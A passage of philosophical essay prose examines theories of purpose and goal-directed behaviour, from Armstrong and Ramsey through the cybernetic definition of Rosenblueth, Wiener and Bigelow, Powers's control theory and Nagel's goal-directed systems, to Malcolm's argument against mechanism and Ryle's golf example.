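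Armstrong's comparison of beliefs to a map is more promising. Late in the 1968 book, he wrote that our perceptual beliefs together are like a large map of our surroundings, and that our other beliefs, such as those about Caesar, extend it. He admitted that his discussion was thin. In *Belief, Truth, and Knowledge* (1973), he developed the comparison and adopted the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map "by which we steer". Godfrey-Smith thinks Armstrong accepts in the later book that the comparison leads away from his earlier analysis.

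People can use the same street map to find the pub, find the church or avoid both. If beliefs are like a map, they can guide everything a person does without each belief having its own typical effect. But a state inside someone's head can serve as a map only if he steers by it. The comparison therefore still relies on purpose to define belief, and beliefs and purposes still depend on each other.

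This is harmless if we define the two together. Godfrey-Smith mentions that the American philosopher David Lewis set out a general method for doing this in 1972. In a very simple version, the walker has two states, X and Y. Light from the barrier changes X. Y starts his legs moving, and X determines which way they go. When light from the pub changes X again, Y ceases. This description gives X the role of the walker's beliefs and Y the role of his purpose without using the words "belief" or "purpose". Physiologists could look for a pair of states in his brain that fit it. A serious definition would need many more connections, because quite simple machines could satisfy one this short.

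Ramsey had given a precise account in 1926 of how beliefs and desires could jointly determine behaviour. On his theory, which he offered as an approximation, people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence and choose the act with the best expected result. Suppose the walker reaches a fork, thinks the left road is probably the right one, and knows that the wrong road will add 600 yards to his walk. A man in a nearby field certainly knows the way. If the walker is 80 per cent confident, he has a one in five chance of walking the extra 600 yards, so the expected extra distance is 120 yards. If he cares only about distance, he will go up to 120 yards out of his way to ask. If he is five-sixths confident, that limit falls to 100 yards.

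An onlooker who knows how the man feels about walking can therefore infer how confident he is from a small difference in behaviour. The onlooker can infer much less from the same detour if the man is enjoying the exercise. Godfrey-Smith thinks Ramsey removed much of the mystery from the connection between behaviour and the mind without reducing one to the other. Ramsey imagined measuring someone's desires by offering him choices between whole courses of the world, but what the person does still depends on what he believes about the offer.

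The objection does more damage to Armstrong's general definition of a mental state than to his account of purpose. That account does not require the desire for a drink to have one typical effect, because a cause that responds to information produces different movements when the agent believes different things. But Armstrong has to give up explaining purposes first and adding beliefs afterwards.

### Thinking with a purpose

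Armstrong applied the same account to thought. A person doing a sum in his head has the purpose of finding the answer, and this purpose starts and sustains a series of mental steps. *Introspection* argues by analogy with the walk. A walker can adjust his steps to the street only if he perceives it. Likewise, a person can adjust his thinking to the stage it has reached only if he is aware of his own current state of mind. Armstrong calls this awareness introspection. He thought that animals and young children probably have it, and that it does not normally involve close attention to oneself.

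He also thought this explained what consciousness is for, a question biologists often ask. Thinking before acting lets a creature try out possible responses in imagination. Armstrong argued that such thinking is useful only if it is purposive, and that it can be purposive only if the creature is aware of its own mental states. Stoljar objects that even if this is true, it does not follow that such awareness has a function, because something can be necessary for a useful activity without having a function of its own. A heart could not pump blood without being located in space, for example, but being located in space is not a biological function.

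Stoljar's main objection is that a state can be sensitive to information in two ways. In what he calls the first-order way, a man who wants to get a drink stops wanting to when he learns that he has one. In the second-order way, he stops when he learns this and is also aware, by introspection, of learning it, which requires information about his own mind as well as about the drink.

Armstrong is right that purposive thinking requires introspection if such thinking needs second-order sensitivity, but wrong if it needs only first-order sensitivity. His examples give no reason to think that it needs second-order sensitivity. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in his head might work out that ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, then add them to get 102. To take the last step he has to retain 60 and 42, but he does not also have to think about the fact that he has been thinking of them. As Stoljar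 says, people doing sums seem to have their minds on mathematics and not on psychology.

Armstrong could reply that the person has to keep his place. On paper, he can see whether he has already multiplied the seven, but in his head he must remember that he has, and what he remembers is a fact about his own thinking. People do sometimes keep their place in this way, especially in long calculations when they lose track. But this does not seem necessary, since working out the 42 may simply lead him to add it to the 60, without his forming any belief about what he has just done.

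Armstrong raised the case of people who solve complex problems in their sleep. He suggested that they are aware of their thoughts but not aware that they are aware of them. Stoljar finds this implausible because a person in deep sleep seems to lack both kinds of awareness. The suggestion also looks like a way of protecting the theory, since its only support is the theory's own claim that purposive thinking requires introspection.

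That claim also conflicts with another part of Armstrong's theory. In *Introspection*, he treats introspection as a kind of inner perception, in which one process in the brain scans another. He insists that the scanning is always distinct from the state it scans, since a mental state can no more be aware of itself than a man can eat himself up. According to the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, the mark of such a perceptual theory is that it allows a rational person to be in a mental state without believing that he is in it, even if he has the relevant concepts and the matter is important to him. But Stoljar argues that if rational thinking requires awareness of one's own purposes, a rational person could not fail in this way, and Armstrong therefore holds the kind of theory he opposed. Armstrong could avoid the conflict by giving up the claim, but he would also lose his explanation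 of what consciousness is for.

Armstrong's account of purpose does not depend on the claim that purposive thinking requires introspection. Stoljar points out that almost all purposive activity involves some mental activity, even when it ends in bodily movement. The walker thinks about which side street to take, and the driver on the monotonous road has to judge when to brake. If such thinking required introspection, the driver could not have driven for miles without any awareness of his own mind, as Armstrong says he did. First-order sensitivity is enough to explain how he stayed on the road, since he needed information about the bends and the traffic but did not need to notice that he had it.

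## Purpose defined as negative feedback, and the objections

For Armstrong, purposes are inner causes that respond to what an agent perceives and believes. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues tried to define purposeful behaviour without mentioning belief or desire, so that the definition would apply equally to a cat and a torpedo.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called their method behaviouristic because it ignores how an object works inside. The investigator records the outside events that change the object (its input) and the changes it produces in its surroundings (its output), then looks for relations between them. Ryle also thought that onlookers could judge conduct without looking inside anyone, but he relied on everyday words such as "careful" and "witty", which people do not use to describe torpedoes.

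### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues first divided behaviour into active and passive. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive because the thrower supplies the energy. They also counted a soaring bird as passive, because the energy that carries it stays in the air outside it.

They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but defended the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that goal, and the movements follow without his choosing which muscles to contract or how hard. They suggested that physiologists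 had failed to explain voluntary action because electrically stimulating the brain's motor areas produces movements but not a purpose.

The third division separates purposeful behaviour that uses feedback from purposeful behaviour that does not. A snake must see a frog before striking at it, but the strike is probably over before the sight of the frog could correct it. In other purposeful behaviour, signals from the goal keep modifying the movement, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls only this kind teleological. Scientists had distrusted the word because it suggested a final cause, a future state that brings about earlier events. On the new definition, teleological behaviour depends on the present gap between the object's state and the goal, so a teleological system can be completely deterministic.

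The last division separates behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not. An amoeba moves towards the place where a source is now, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the path of the stone as well as the target's. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in their capacity for higher orders of prediction.

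This scheme puts people and machines on one scale. The authors knew that metal and protein work very differently, but said that no qualitative difference between the behaviour of machines and organisms had appeared so far.

### A heater in numbers

A household thermostat usually switches the heating fully on or fully off. The arithmetic is simpler for a heater that can run at any strength. Let *d* be the temperature outside, and suppose that an unheated room would be equally cold. If the heater adds *h* degrees, the room temperature *v* is

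v = h + d.

The heater's output depends on the error, r − v, where *r* is the set point:

h = G(r − v).

*G* is the gain, the number of degrees of heating that the heater supplies for each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives v = G(r − v) + d, and therefore

v = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

With a set point of 20 degrees and a gain of 50, the room settles at 1010/51, or 19.80 degrees, when it is 10 degrees outside. When the temperature outside falls to zero, the room settles at 1000/51, or 19.61 degrees. It cools by only about a fifth of a degree because the heater's output doubles, from 9.80 degrees of heating to 19.61. If the heater had jammed at 9.80, the room would have fallen to 9.80 degrees.

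The room never quite reaches 20 degrees in this weather, because with no error the heater would produce no heat. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, points out that a thermostat's output rises and falls with the weather, which it does not measure, while the room temperature, which it does measure, hardly changes. Someone who compared the room temperature with the heating bill would find no clear relation.

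The heater can also lose much of its power with little effect on the room's temperature. If age reduces the gain from 50 to 40, the room settles at 19.76 degrees instead of 19.80 when it is 10 degrees outside. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a practical use of this. In 1927, Harold Black of Bell Laboratories was trying to design telephone amplifiers that could work on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years while their vacuum tubes weakened. He gave the amplifiers far more power than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it, so changes in the tubes barely affected the signal.

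The formula gives the temperature at which the room settles, and assumes that it does settle. Suppose instead that a system which can both heat and cool takes a reading, makes a correction, and waits before taking another reading. If each correction removes *k* times the error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, and continues towards zero. With *k* = 2.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too hot and then 9 degrees too cold, because each correction is in the right direction but much too large. The errors shrink only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

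### The patient with the glass of water

Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that follows a moving light and fails in this way. They compared it to a patient with a diseased cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. At rest he shows no obvious trouble, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further from side to side as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

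They noted a striking resemblance between the patient's tremor and the machine's swinging, but gave no measurements. Even so, his case gives some reason to think that ordinary reaching depends on feedback, since his reaching goes wrong as a feedback system would. It is less helpful for the claim that purpose *is* negative feedback, because he still means to drink while his hand is swinging, although the feedback that should steady it has, by their own description of the machine, become positive. They could reply that the error still drives his hand, only badly. But then the corrections do not have to reduce the error, and it becomes harder to tell from his movements alone what he is trying to do.

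### Powers: organisms control what they perceive

William Powers, an American engineer who turned to psychology, thought that cybernetics had misdescribed its own machines. Powers (1978) argues in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a control system controls its input, not its output. A room heater, for example, keeps the reading at its sensor steady. People think of it as controlling the warmth of the room because that is what they bought it for, but if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater shuts down and the rest of the room goes cold.

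A car's cruise control is a similar case. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, an introduction to Powers's theory, describes it in detail. The device measures the speed of the wheels and adjusts the fuel. It compensates for hills, headwinds and a heavy trailer without detecting any of them. A driver who uses it can therefore predict when he will arrive but not how much fuel he will burn.

The same is true of muscles. Following the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, Yin argues that signals from the brain do not determine a movement by themselves, because wind, slopes and stiff door handles also affect it. If someone recorded the activity in a man's nerves as he walked home and replayed it the next day, it would not take him home again. The man going to the pub likewise makes different movements each time, but he always sees himself getting nearer.

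Powers blamed part of the confusion on a diagram in Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948), in which an arrow marked "input" enters the part that computes the error. Psychologists took this arrow to mean a stimulus reaching the senses, but it stands for the reference signal, which gives the set point. A householder sets a heater's reference signal from outside, whereas according to Powers, an organism's is set by processes inside it, and "purpose" is another name for this signal.

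In Powers's example, an experiment requires a person to move a lever to keep a spot on a screen next to a mark. The experimenter calls any gap between the two an error. But the person could decide to hold the spot an inch to the left of the mark, and succeed. The experimenter would then record a constant error, although from the person's point of view there would be none. Experimenters usually avoid this by telling people where to keep the spot, and Powers complained that they then left the person's ability to choose out of their theory.

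He proposed a test for what a system controls. The investigator guesses at a variable and calculates how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance. If he then applies the disturbance and the variable moves far less than he calculated, the system may be controlling it. In the heater example, a fall of ten degrees outside would cool the room by ten degrees if unopposed, but it cools the room by only a fifth of a degree, so room temperature passes the test. The amount of heat the heater supplies fails, because it changes by almost ten degrees. The investigator must also check that the system itself opposes the disturbance, and that it does so by sensing the variable. For instance, if he covers the screen, the person should no longer be able to hold the spot in place.

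This test improves on asking whether behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, because the investigator can find out that he is wrong. But he must first think of the right variable. A man walking to the pub also keeps his balance and avoids puddles, and he would pass the test for both, though he didn't go out to do either.

Powers treats purpose as an inner state that guides behaviour, which brings him closer to Armstrong than to the 1943 method. Yin would resist the comparison, since he holds that explaining a control system by prior causes is always wrong. That seems too strong. The heater's output at noon depends on a reading taken just before noon, and that reading depends partly on the heat supplied earlier, so each step has an ordinary prior cause. But Yin is right that no one-way chain runs from stimulus to response, because the response keeps changing the stimulus.

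### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Wiener's book drew attention back to the 1943 paper, and the American philosopher Richard Taylor critically examined the 1943 paper's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The 1943 paper counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor observed that a static object would therefore be behaving if other things moved around it, as a milestone would when a cart went past.

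This objection is weak. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had already said that its notion of behaviour was too broad to be useful until divided, and a milestone supplies no energy, so its behaviour is not active and therefore cannot be purposeful. Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" matters more. The paper used the word to define a goal but did not explain it, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation to each other. On that reading, almost any final state could be a goal. A car that runs out of fuel beside a church, for example, would have reached a goal because it has a definite spatial relation to the church.

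The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* included both Taylor's article and a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener. They wrote that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything, if not everything, in the paper he was criticising, and they rebuked him for not giving his own account of purpose. Their main example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

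It may make no difference to the steering. In both cases the car turns when the man turns, and an engineer could use the same equations. But we also want to know, for example, whether the driver would brake if he saw that he was chasing the wrong man. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that this is only more behaviour, which a better machine could match. They would then have to admit that much of what we mean by the driver's purpose does not show in the chase.

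They also answered the suggestion that a machine has only its designer's purposes. As Tugby notes in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), they pointed out that someone could design a weapon that is organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to his intentions. The designer does not want those people dead, so the weapon's goal cannot simply be his.

In a rejoinder in the same issue, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purposive behaviour, but he did not accept that the omission weakened his criticisms. He explained such behaviour by what the agent wants and believes, and he allowed that the agent may not be thinking of either. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor added that a person does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is. He pointed out that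 the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, in a paper that used thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

The remark about self-knowledge is an objection to any definition of purpose that depends on how an observer may interpret behaviour. It is a weaker objection to Powers, because his reference signal is already in the agent. Taylor's own account has much in common with the one Armstrong gave in 1968, and it has the same difficulty of defining belief without mentioning wants, or wants without mentioning belief. Still, Taylor had found the weakness in the 1943 definition, which gives no rule for picking out one final state as the goal.

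### Goals that do not exist and goals never reached

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, purposeful behaviour requires some signals from the goal. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people search for things that do not exist. Suppose a man searches a drawer for a key, not knowing that his wife has melted it down. The key no longer exists, so it sends him no signals. He receives signals from the drawer, but they do not explain why he is looking for a key rather than a stamp.

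Powers's version of the theory handles this case better because it does not need signals from the goal. On his account, a reference signal in the man's brain specifies what he would see if he found the key, and this signal is present even if the key is missing. He goes on looking because what he sees does not match it. But we then need to know what makes a state of his brain specify a key. Tugby mentions other theorists who appealed to inner representations of goals, and objects that very simple goal-directed systems can hardly have representations in a literal sense.

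Even if the goal exists, behaviour may never reach it. Several theorists after 1943 defined a goal-directed system by its record of reaching some outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. A machine that always overshoots has no such record, and it is unclear how it differs from a machine with no goal. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. Dropping the demand for success leads to another of Scheffler's objections. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its posture fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also others, such as that it is after a bird.

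The natural reply is that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby tests this reply against several cases. Suppose the owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse came out, and the cat would have gone for the salmon. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, though it was waiting for one. A theorist can answer this by requiring the cat's state of mind to stay the same throughout. But a hunting bird may systematically miss and only wound its prey, because shadows confuse it, for example, with no change in its state of mind. If the theorist adds "provided that no obstacle intervenes", he has to say what an obstacle is. He cannot list them all, and if an obstacle is whatever would prevent the catch, he has said only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

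Scheffler's bowl of cream raises the opposite problem. The cat would have gone after cream if someone had put it nearby, but it was not crouching there to get cream. The cybernetic theorist can handle this case better by asking what keeps the cat there. The cat will probably leave after a while if it sees someone plaster over the hole, but it will stay if someone pours away the cream in the kitchen. Its crouching depends on information about the hole, not the cream, so the theorist has a reason to treat the mouse as the goal. The goal is still not fully definite, since a clockwork mouse might hold the cat's attention just as well. Perhaps a cat's goals are not that definite, but people's often are, since a man who wants his own key will keep searching if he finds one that only looks like it.

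Tugby doubts that a system's goal can be defined by what the system would do, because philosophers who tried to define dispositions such as fragility in this way met very similar counterexamples. He does not claim to have proved that it can't be done. He suggests that being directed at a goal may be a real property of certain systems, which explains what they would do but does not consist in it. The machine that always overshoots could then have a goal and fail to reach it. But this view gives up the 1943 hope of defining purpose in terms that any engineer could measure.

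### The marble in the bowl

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It does this from any direction, even if someone flicks it off course. In the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directed systems, a system is plastic if it can reach an outcome by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances within certain limits. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that the marble is both plastic and persistent. A pendulum coming to rest is too, as is almost anything that returns to equilibrium.

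Nagel saw this and did not want to call all these things goal-directed, since the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. He added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that any value of one can occur at a given moment with any value of the others. In the bowl, the marble's position fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two are not independent.

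Bedau considers several readings of this condition. If it requires only that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because gravity acts on the bob and the air temperature changes the length of the band. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath meets it, though neither pendulum has a goal. If instead the disturbance has to be independent of whatever corrects it, the condition excludes the marble but also excludes the systems that Nagel wanted to include. The heater, for example, has to supply 19.61 degrees of heating when it is zero degrees outside, and it could not keep the room warm if its output were independent of the cold.

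Nagel therefore revised the condition. The disturbance and the correction must be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself produces. His example was the governor of a steam engine, in which a spinning shaft carries two metal balls on arms. When the engine runs faster, the balls fly outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any angle. The arms follow the speed because the governor is connected to the engine, not because of the laws of nature alone.

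Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it, the forces that move the marble away no longer produce a force that brings it back, so the balance depended on how the bowl was built. Nagel might answer that an unhitched governor still has arms, which can take up any angle, whereas no part that did the correcting survives when the bowl breaks. But this is a difference in how the two devices are put together, and it is not obvious why having a detachable part should give a system a goal.

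Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone, not because the system is too simple. His example of a very complicated system without a goal is a pendulum with a steel bob, hanging on a rubber band from a balloon above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the length of the band. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movements would help the animal stay upright, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system.

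The example is persuasive about organs but less so about goals in general. If the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined hunts innocent people by mistake, it may benefit nobody, but it still hunts them. Bedau could reply that its makers expected to benefit from it. But they expected to benefit from the death of somebody else, so their expectation does not explain why the weapon is hunting these people.

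The 1943 classification excludes the marble more simply. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the marble's behaviour is passive because the marble supplies none of the energy for its return. But the classification also makes the soaring bird's behaviour passive, even when the bird is searching for food.

### What counts as feedback

In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) noticed that the cyberneticians and their critics had both accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. Critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the word "teleological" and the decision to ignore what goes on inside a system. Wimsatt thought the concept of feedback needed the same scrutiny.

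The marble gives a reason to agree with him. Taylor had said that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose what it is doing. A marble rolling up the side of a bowl reaches a steeper part, which slows it and sends it back. The equations are also alike. For small movements, the force returning the marble is K(0 − x), where *x* is its distance from the bottom and *K* depends on the bowl and the marble's weight. The heater's output is G(r − v). If feedback just means having equations of this form, the marble has it, with a set point of zero. It could even pass the first part of Powers's test, because a steady push moves it much less in a bowl than on a level table.

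Distinguishing the heater from the marble by saying that the heater has a sensor requires looking inside the system, which the 1943 method excludes. Most people would draw the distinction this way, since the candle can make the heater respond to the wrong temperature and nothing comparable can happen to the marble. They would also have to say what makes something a sensor. The float in a cistern is one, though it is only a light object that the water lifts and is physically no more sophisticated than a marble.

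One answer is that the float controls something much more powerful than itself. Moving the valve takes little force, but the valve controls water under mains pressure. The heater's sensor likewise controls the heating, and a soaring bird controls its use of the rising air with small movements of its wings. The marble controls no such supply. If feedback requires a small change to control a larger, separate source of energy, the marble is excluded and the bird is included again. But some weather would also meet this requirement. Suppose a warm patch of sea gives off more vapour, which forms clouds that block the sunlight until the water cools. A little vapour then controls a great deal of solar energy and keeps the sea's temperature fairly steady, but nobody thinks the sea is trying to keep cool.

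## The view that purposive explanation is not mechanical

Clouds may keep a patch of sea at a steady temperature, even though the sea has no purpose. A cybernetic theorist can respond by looking for a stricter definition of feedback. Other philosophers thought no such definition would help, because explaining behaviour by its purpose does not describe a mechanism.

### Behaviour that occurs because a goal requires it

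The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who argued with Wiener) defended a view of this kind in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He held that a teleological explanation says that behaviour occurred because it was required for a goal. This need not mean that a future event causes a present one. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates the condition as a property that an animal has now: its build and situation are such that if it soon does a certain thing, it will reach the goal shortly afterwards. An animal has eating as its goal if it reliably does whatever is within its power and would lead to eating in this way. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so will lead to eating.

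A homing missile fits the same pattern, since it turns when turning will bring it to the target. But engineers can explain the turn by the missile's seeker, circuits and fins, without mentioning that a hit requires it. Charles Taylor asked whether scientists can explain animal and human behaviour in the same way. If they cannot, the teleological law is basic. Under such a law, an animal would tend towards one result rather than others, whereas Newton's law of inertia gives no direction of motion priority. He thought that stimulus-response psychologists had failed to account for human action, but he regarded the choice between the two kinds of law as an empirical question that the evidence had not yet settled.

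Charles Taylor also held that the link between intending and acting is part of what "intend" means. If nothing stops a man from acting and he still does not act, he did not intend to. Taylor concluded that no more basic law could account for this link, which seems to make whether purposive explanation is mechanical a question of meaning, not evidence. He can still treat it as a question of evidence if the evidence decides only whether anyone has intentions. But then scientists who found a mechanism behind all human behaviour would have shown that nobody has intentions, rather than explaining how intentions lead to action.

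### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm (1968) argued for that alarming conclusion in detail in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. He imagined a finished neurophysiology that could explain and predict every movement of the human body except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, an organism of a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state. The laws would not refer to desires or purposes. Malcolm used "mechanism" for the view that such a theory is true of humans and other animals with nervous systems.

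Malcolm's main example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. The everyday explanation relies on the principle that anyone who wants his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb it unless something stops him or puts him off, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that somebody will take the ladder away. Malcolm held that this principle is true by virtue of its meaning, so if nothing held the man back and he stayed on the ground, he did not really want the hat. A neural law, by contrast, may be false if the state that is supposed to raise a man's right hand fails to raise it when his arm is neither broken nor tied down.

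Malcolm inferred that neural laws could never be more basic than the principles of everyday explanation, because those principles are true by meaning. He contrasted them with the regularity that people who go without food get hungry, which would fail if a certain chemical change in the body's cells did not occur. A principle that is true by meaning cannot fail, so it cannot depend on anything in this way. But science may still be able to explain why such a principle applies in a particular case. It is true by meaning that a poison harms anyone who swallows it unless something prevents the harm, yet chemists can explain why arsenic is a poison. Physiologists might similarly explain what makes it true that a man wants his hat, even if they have nothing to add to the principle about what people with wants will do.

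Malcolm's central argument starts from the completeness of the imagined theory:

1. If the theory is true, the state of the man's nervous system is enough to produce his movements up the ladder.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it. So his intention did not cause his movements, and no intention ever causes any movement.
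4. Purposes are so closely tied to behaviour that a creature whose purposes never affected what it did would have no purposes.
5. So if the theory is true, nobody has purposes, and the same goes for desires and intentions to act.

Charles Taylor had held that in every action the agent's intention brings the behaviour about. Malcolm disagreed, because a driver who brakes suddenly does so intentionally but has no earlier intention to brake. Malcolm thought that calling the braking intentional describes the kind of action it is and does not give its cause. Mechanism might then be compatible with things that people do intentionally but for no further purpose, such as rocking in a chair. Malcolm replied that intentional activities have parts, which people do in order to do the whole. Someone painting a wall for no particular reason still dips the brush in order to paint. If nobody ever did one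 thing in order to do another, nobody could intentionally paint or rock.

Stating something is also an intentional act, so if someone states that mechanism is true, his statement must be false. Malcolm compared this with a man who says that he is unconscious. Other people can truly say that the man is unconscious, but nobody could truly state mechanism or have reasons of his own for stating it. Malcolm accepted that this does not make mechanism false, since it could be true of a world in which nobody ever asserted anything. The paradox also gives no independent support to the five steps, because it arises only if they are sound.

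### Whether he would have climbed anyway

The second step is the weakest. Even if one state is enough to produce an effect, the effect might not have happened if something else had been missing. The motion of the molecules in boiling water may be enough to crack a cold glass. Yet the glass would not have cracked if the water had been cool, because the molecules would have been moving more slowly. In the same way, if the man had not wanted his hat, his nervous system might not have been in the state that moved his legs.

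Malcolm supported the second step with the case of a man who turns a knob just as a hidden electrical device opens the door. The device has no connection with the knob, so the man did not open the door. Malcolm then imagined a second device that turns the knob, and finally a physiological cause that moves the man's hand. But the door would have opened whether or not the man turned the knob. We can say that his hand would have moved whether or not he intended it to only if the neural state could have been present without the intention.

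Malcolm considered three ways of arguing that it could not have been. One is Armstrong's view that the intention is a state of the brain. Malcolm replied that it makes no sense to try to discover whether an intention is located in the brain, and that we could only stipulate that it is. Armstrong has a good answer, because he defines an intention as the state that produces and adjusts certain behaviour, so to look for the intention's location is to look for that state.

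Malcolm also asked how having an intention could be the same property as being in a neural condition, and not just one that always accompanies it. This question is harder, especially because Armstrong allowed that different physical states could play the same mental role. But to block the second step, Armstrong need only claim that the state that moved this man was his intention to get the hat. Other creatures could have the same intention by being in a different physical state.

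Another view, epiphenomenalism, holds that the neural state causes both the intention and the movement, while the intention causes nothing. Malcolm objected that people might then always do the opposite of what they intended, which he said makes no sense. His remaining opponent, a behaviourist, holds that intending to climb the ladder consists in making the usual preparations and remarks and then climbing it. Malcolm pointed out that a man may intend to climb and then stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous, so the definition would have to mention other thoughts and wants.

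Both objections are sound, so Malcolm's argument is a problem for people who accept a complete physiology but give intentions no place in it. It is much less of a problem for Armstrong. Jaegwon Kim later argued in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* that one event cannot have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. Armstrong can accept this principle because, on his theory, the two explanations describe the same state in different words and so are not independent.

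In *How is mechanism conceivable?*, Charles Taylor later asked whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanist. If physiologists could state the laws of the brain only by mentioning what its processes are for, their theory might be complete without excluding purposes. Malcolm's argument would not apply to such a theory, because the theory Malcolm imagined leaves purposes out. This is possible, but physiologists have not needed such laws to explain how nerves make muscles contract.

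In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced and did not think he had proved that one sequence of movements could not have both kinds of explanation. He noticed that sounds stop seeming like speech when we think of them as effects of nerve impulses, but he could not rule out that a misleading picture caused this. He hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view. In *Mechanism and Rationality*, Williamson has since argued that the two explanations are incompatible and responded to several attempts to reconcile them.

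### Two questions about one event

The most common argument for this view is that purposive and mechanical explanations answer different questions. The philosopher A. I. Melden, whom Malcolm quotes, held that physiologists explain bodily movements while purposes explain actions, and that physiological causes are irrelevant to understanding an action. Ryle made a similar point in a passage that Place quotes, where he wrote that a golfer can conform to the laws of ballistics, obey the rules of golf and play elegantly, all at once. A physicist could calculate where the ball will land without knowing whether the player broke a rule or was aiming at the green.

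As it stands, Ryle's example is not an adequate reply to Malcolm. The laws of ballistics apply to the ball once the club has struck it, but Malcolm's imagined theory also covers the swing of the player's arms, in which he exercises his skill. The compatibilist therefore has to show that "What produced these movements?" and "What was he doing it for?" can both have true answers when asked about the same movements.

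The purposive and physiological explanations can both be true, though they are not as independent as Melden thought. If the man climbed the ladder to get his hat, he would probably have stayed on the ground if the hat had landed on the lawn. The physiologist can agree, provided that the sight of the hat on the roof helped to put the man's nervous system into the state that moved him. Malcolm's imagined theory allows for this, since he accepted that sounds, smells and other stimuli affect the nervous system. But if physiologists found that the man's legs would have carried him up the ladder wherever the hat was, then he was not climbing to get it. So a physiological discovery could refute a purposive explanation, but a physiological explanation does not refute one merely by being complete.

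The same distinction applies to Malcolm's story of a small boy running after a ball. Malcolm imagined a technician who predicts every movement of the boy's limbs "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball". The technician might need to examine only the boy's brain, because the ball has already affected it through his eyes. In that case the boy is still chasing the ball. But if the boy would have run the same way had the ball bounced in the opposite direction, he is not chasing it. Malcolm then imagined the technician controlling the boy's movements at will. If the technician ignores the ball, the boy is again not chasing it, and this case probably explains much of the feeling that a complete physiology would leave no room for purposes.

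### What Ryle meant by "machine"

Ryle's remark about golf comes from a section called "The Bogy of Mechanism", in which he also wrote, "Men are not machines, not even ghost-ridden machines." The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin (1967) took Ryle to be rejecting the theory that physics and chemistry can explain all the phenomena of life. Place reports that Medlin used the golf passage to argue against this rejection. If a stroke can obey mechanical laws and still be skilful, a man can act skilfully and virtuously even if all his movements have physical explanations. Ryle would then have no reason to resist the theory. Place counts this among the most serious criticisms of Ryle's book.

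But Place adds that the dispute depends on what "machine" means. If a machine is something people build to save effort, men are obviously not machines. If it is any system that takes in energy and converts it into a form that helps the system survive, every living organism is a machine. Place thought that Ryle's denial made better sense if "mechanical" was taken in another way. To explain it, he compared a four-stroke engine, which repeats the same cycle of intake, compression, combustion and exhaust, with the events that led from the assassination in Sarajevo in June 1914 to the First World War, which will never repeat.

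In the engine, the background conditions stay constant and the triggering events recur in order, whereas in the historical case both differ at each step. Place noted that this difference does not separate living things from lifeless ones, since the circulation of the blood is a repeating cycle and the weather is not. He thought Ryle was right to deny that human conduct as a whole is mechanical in the way the engine is.

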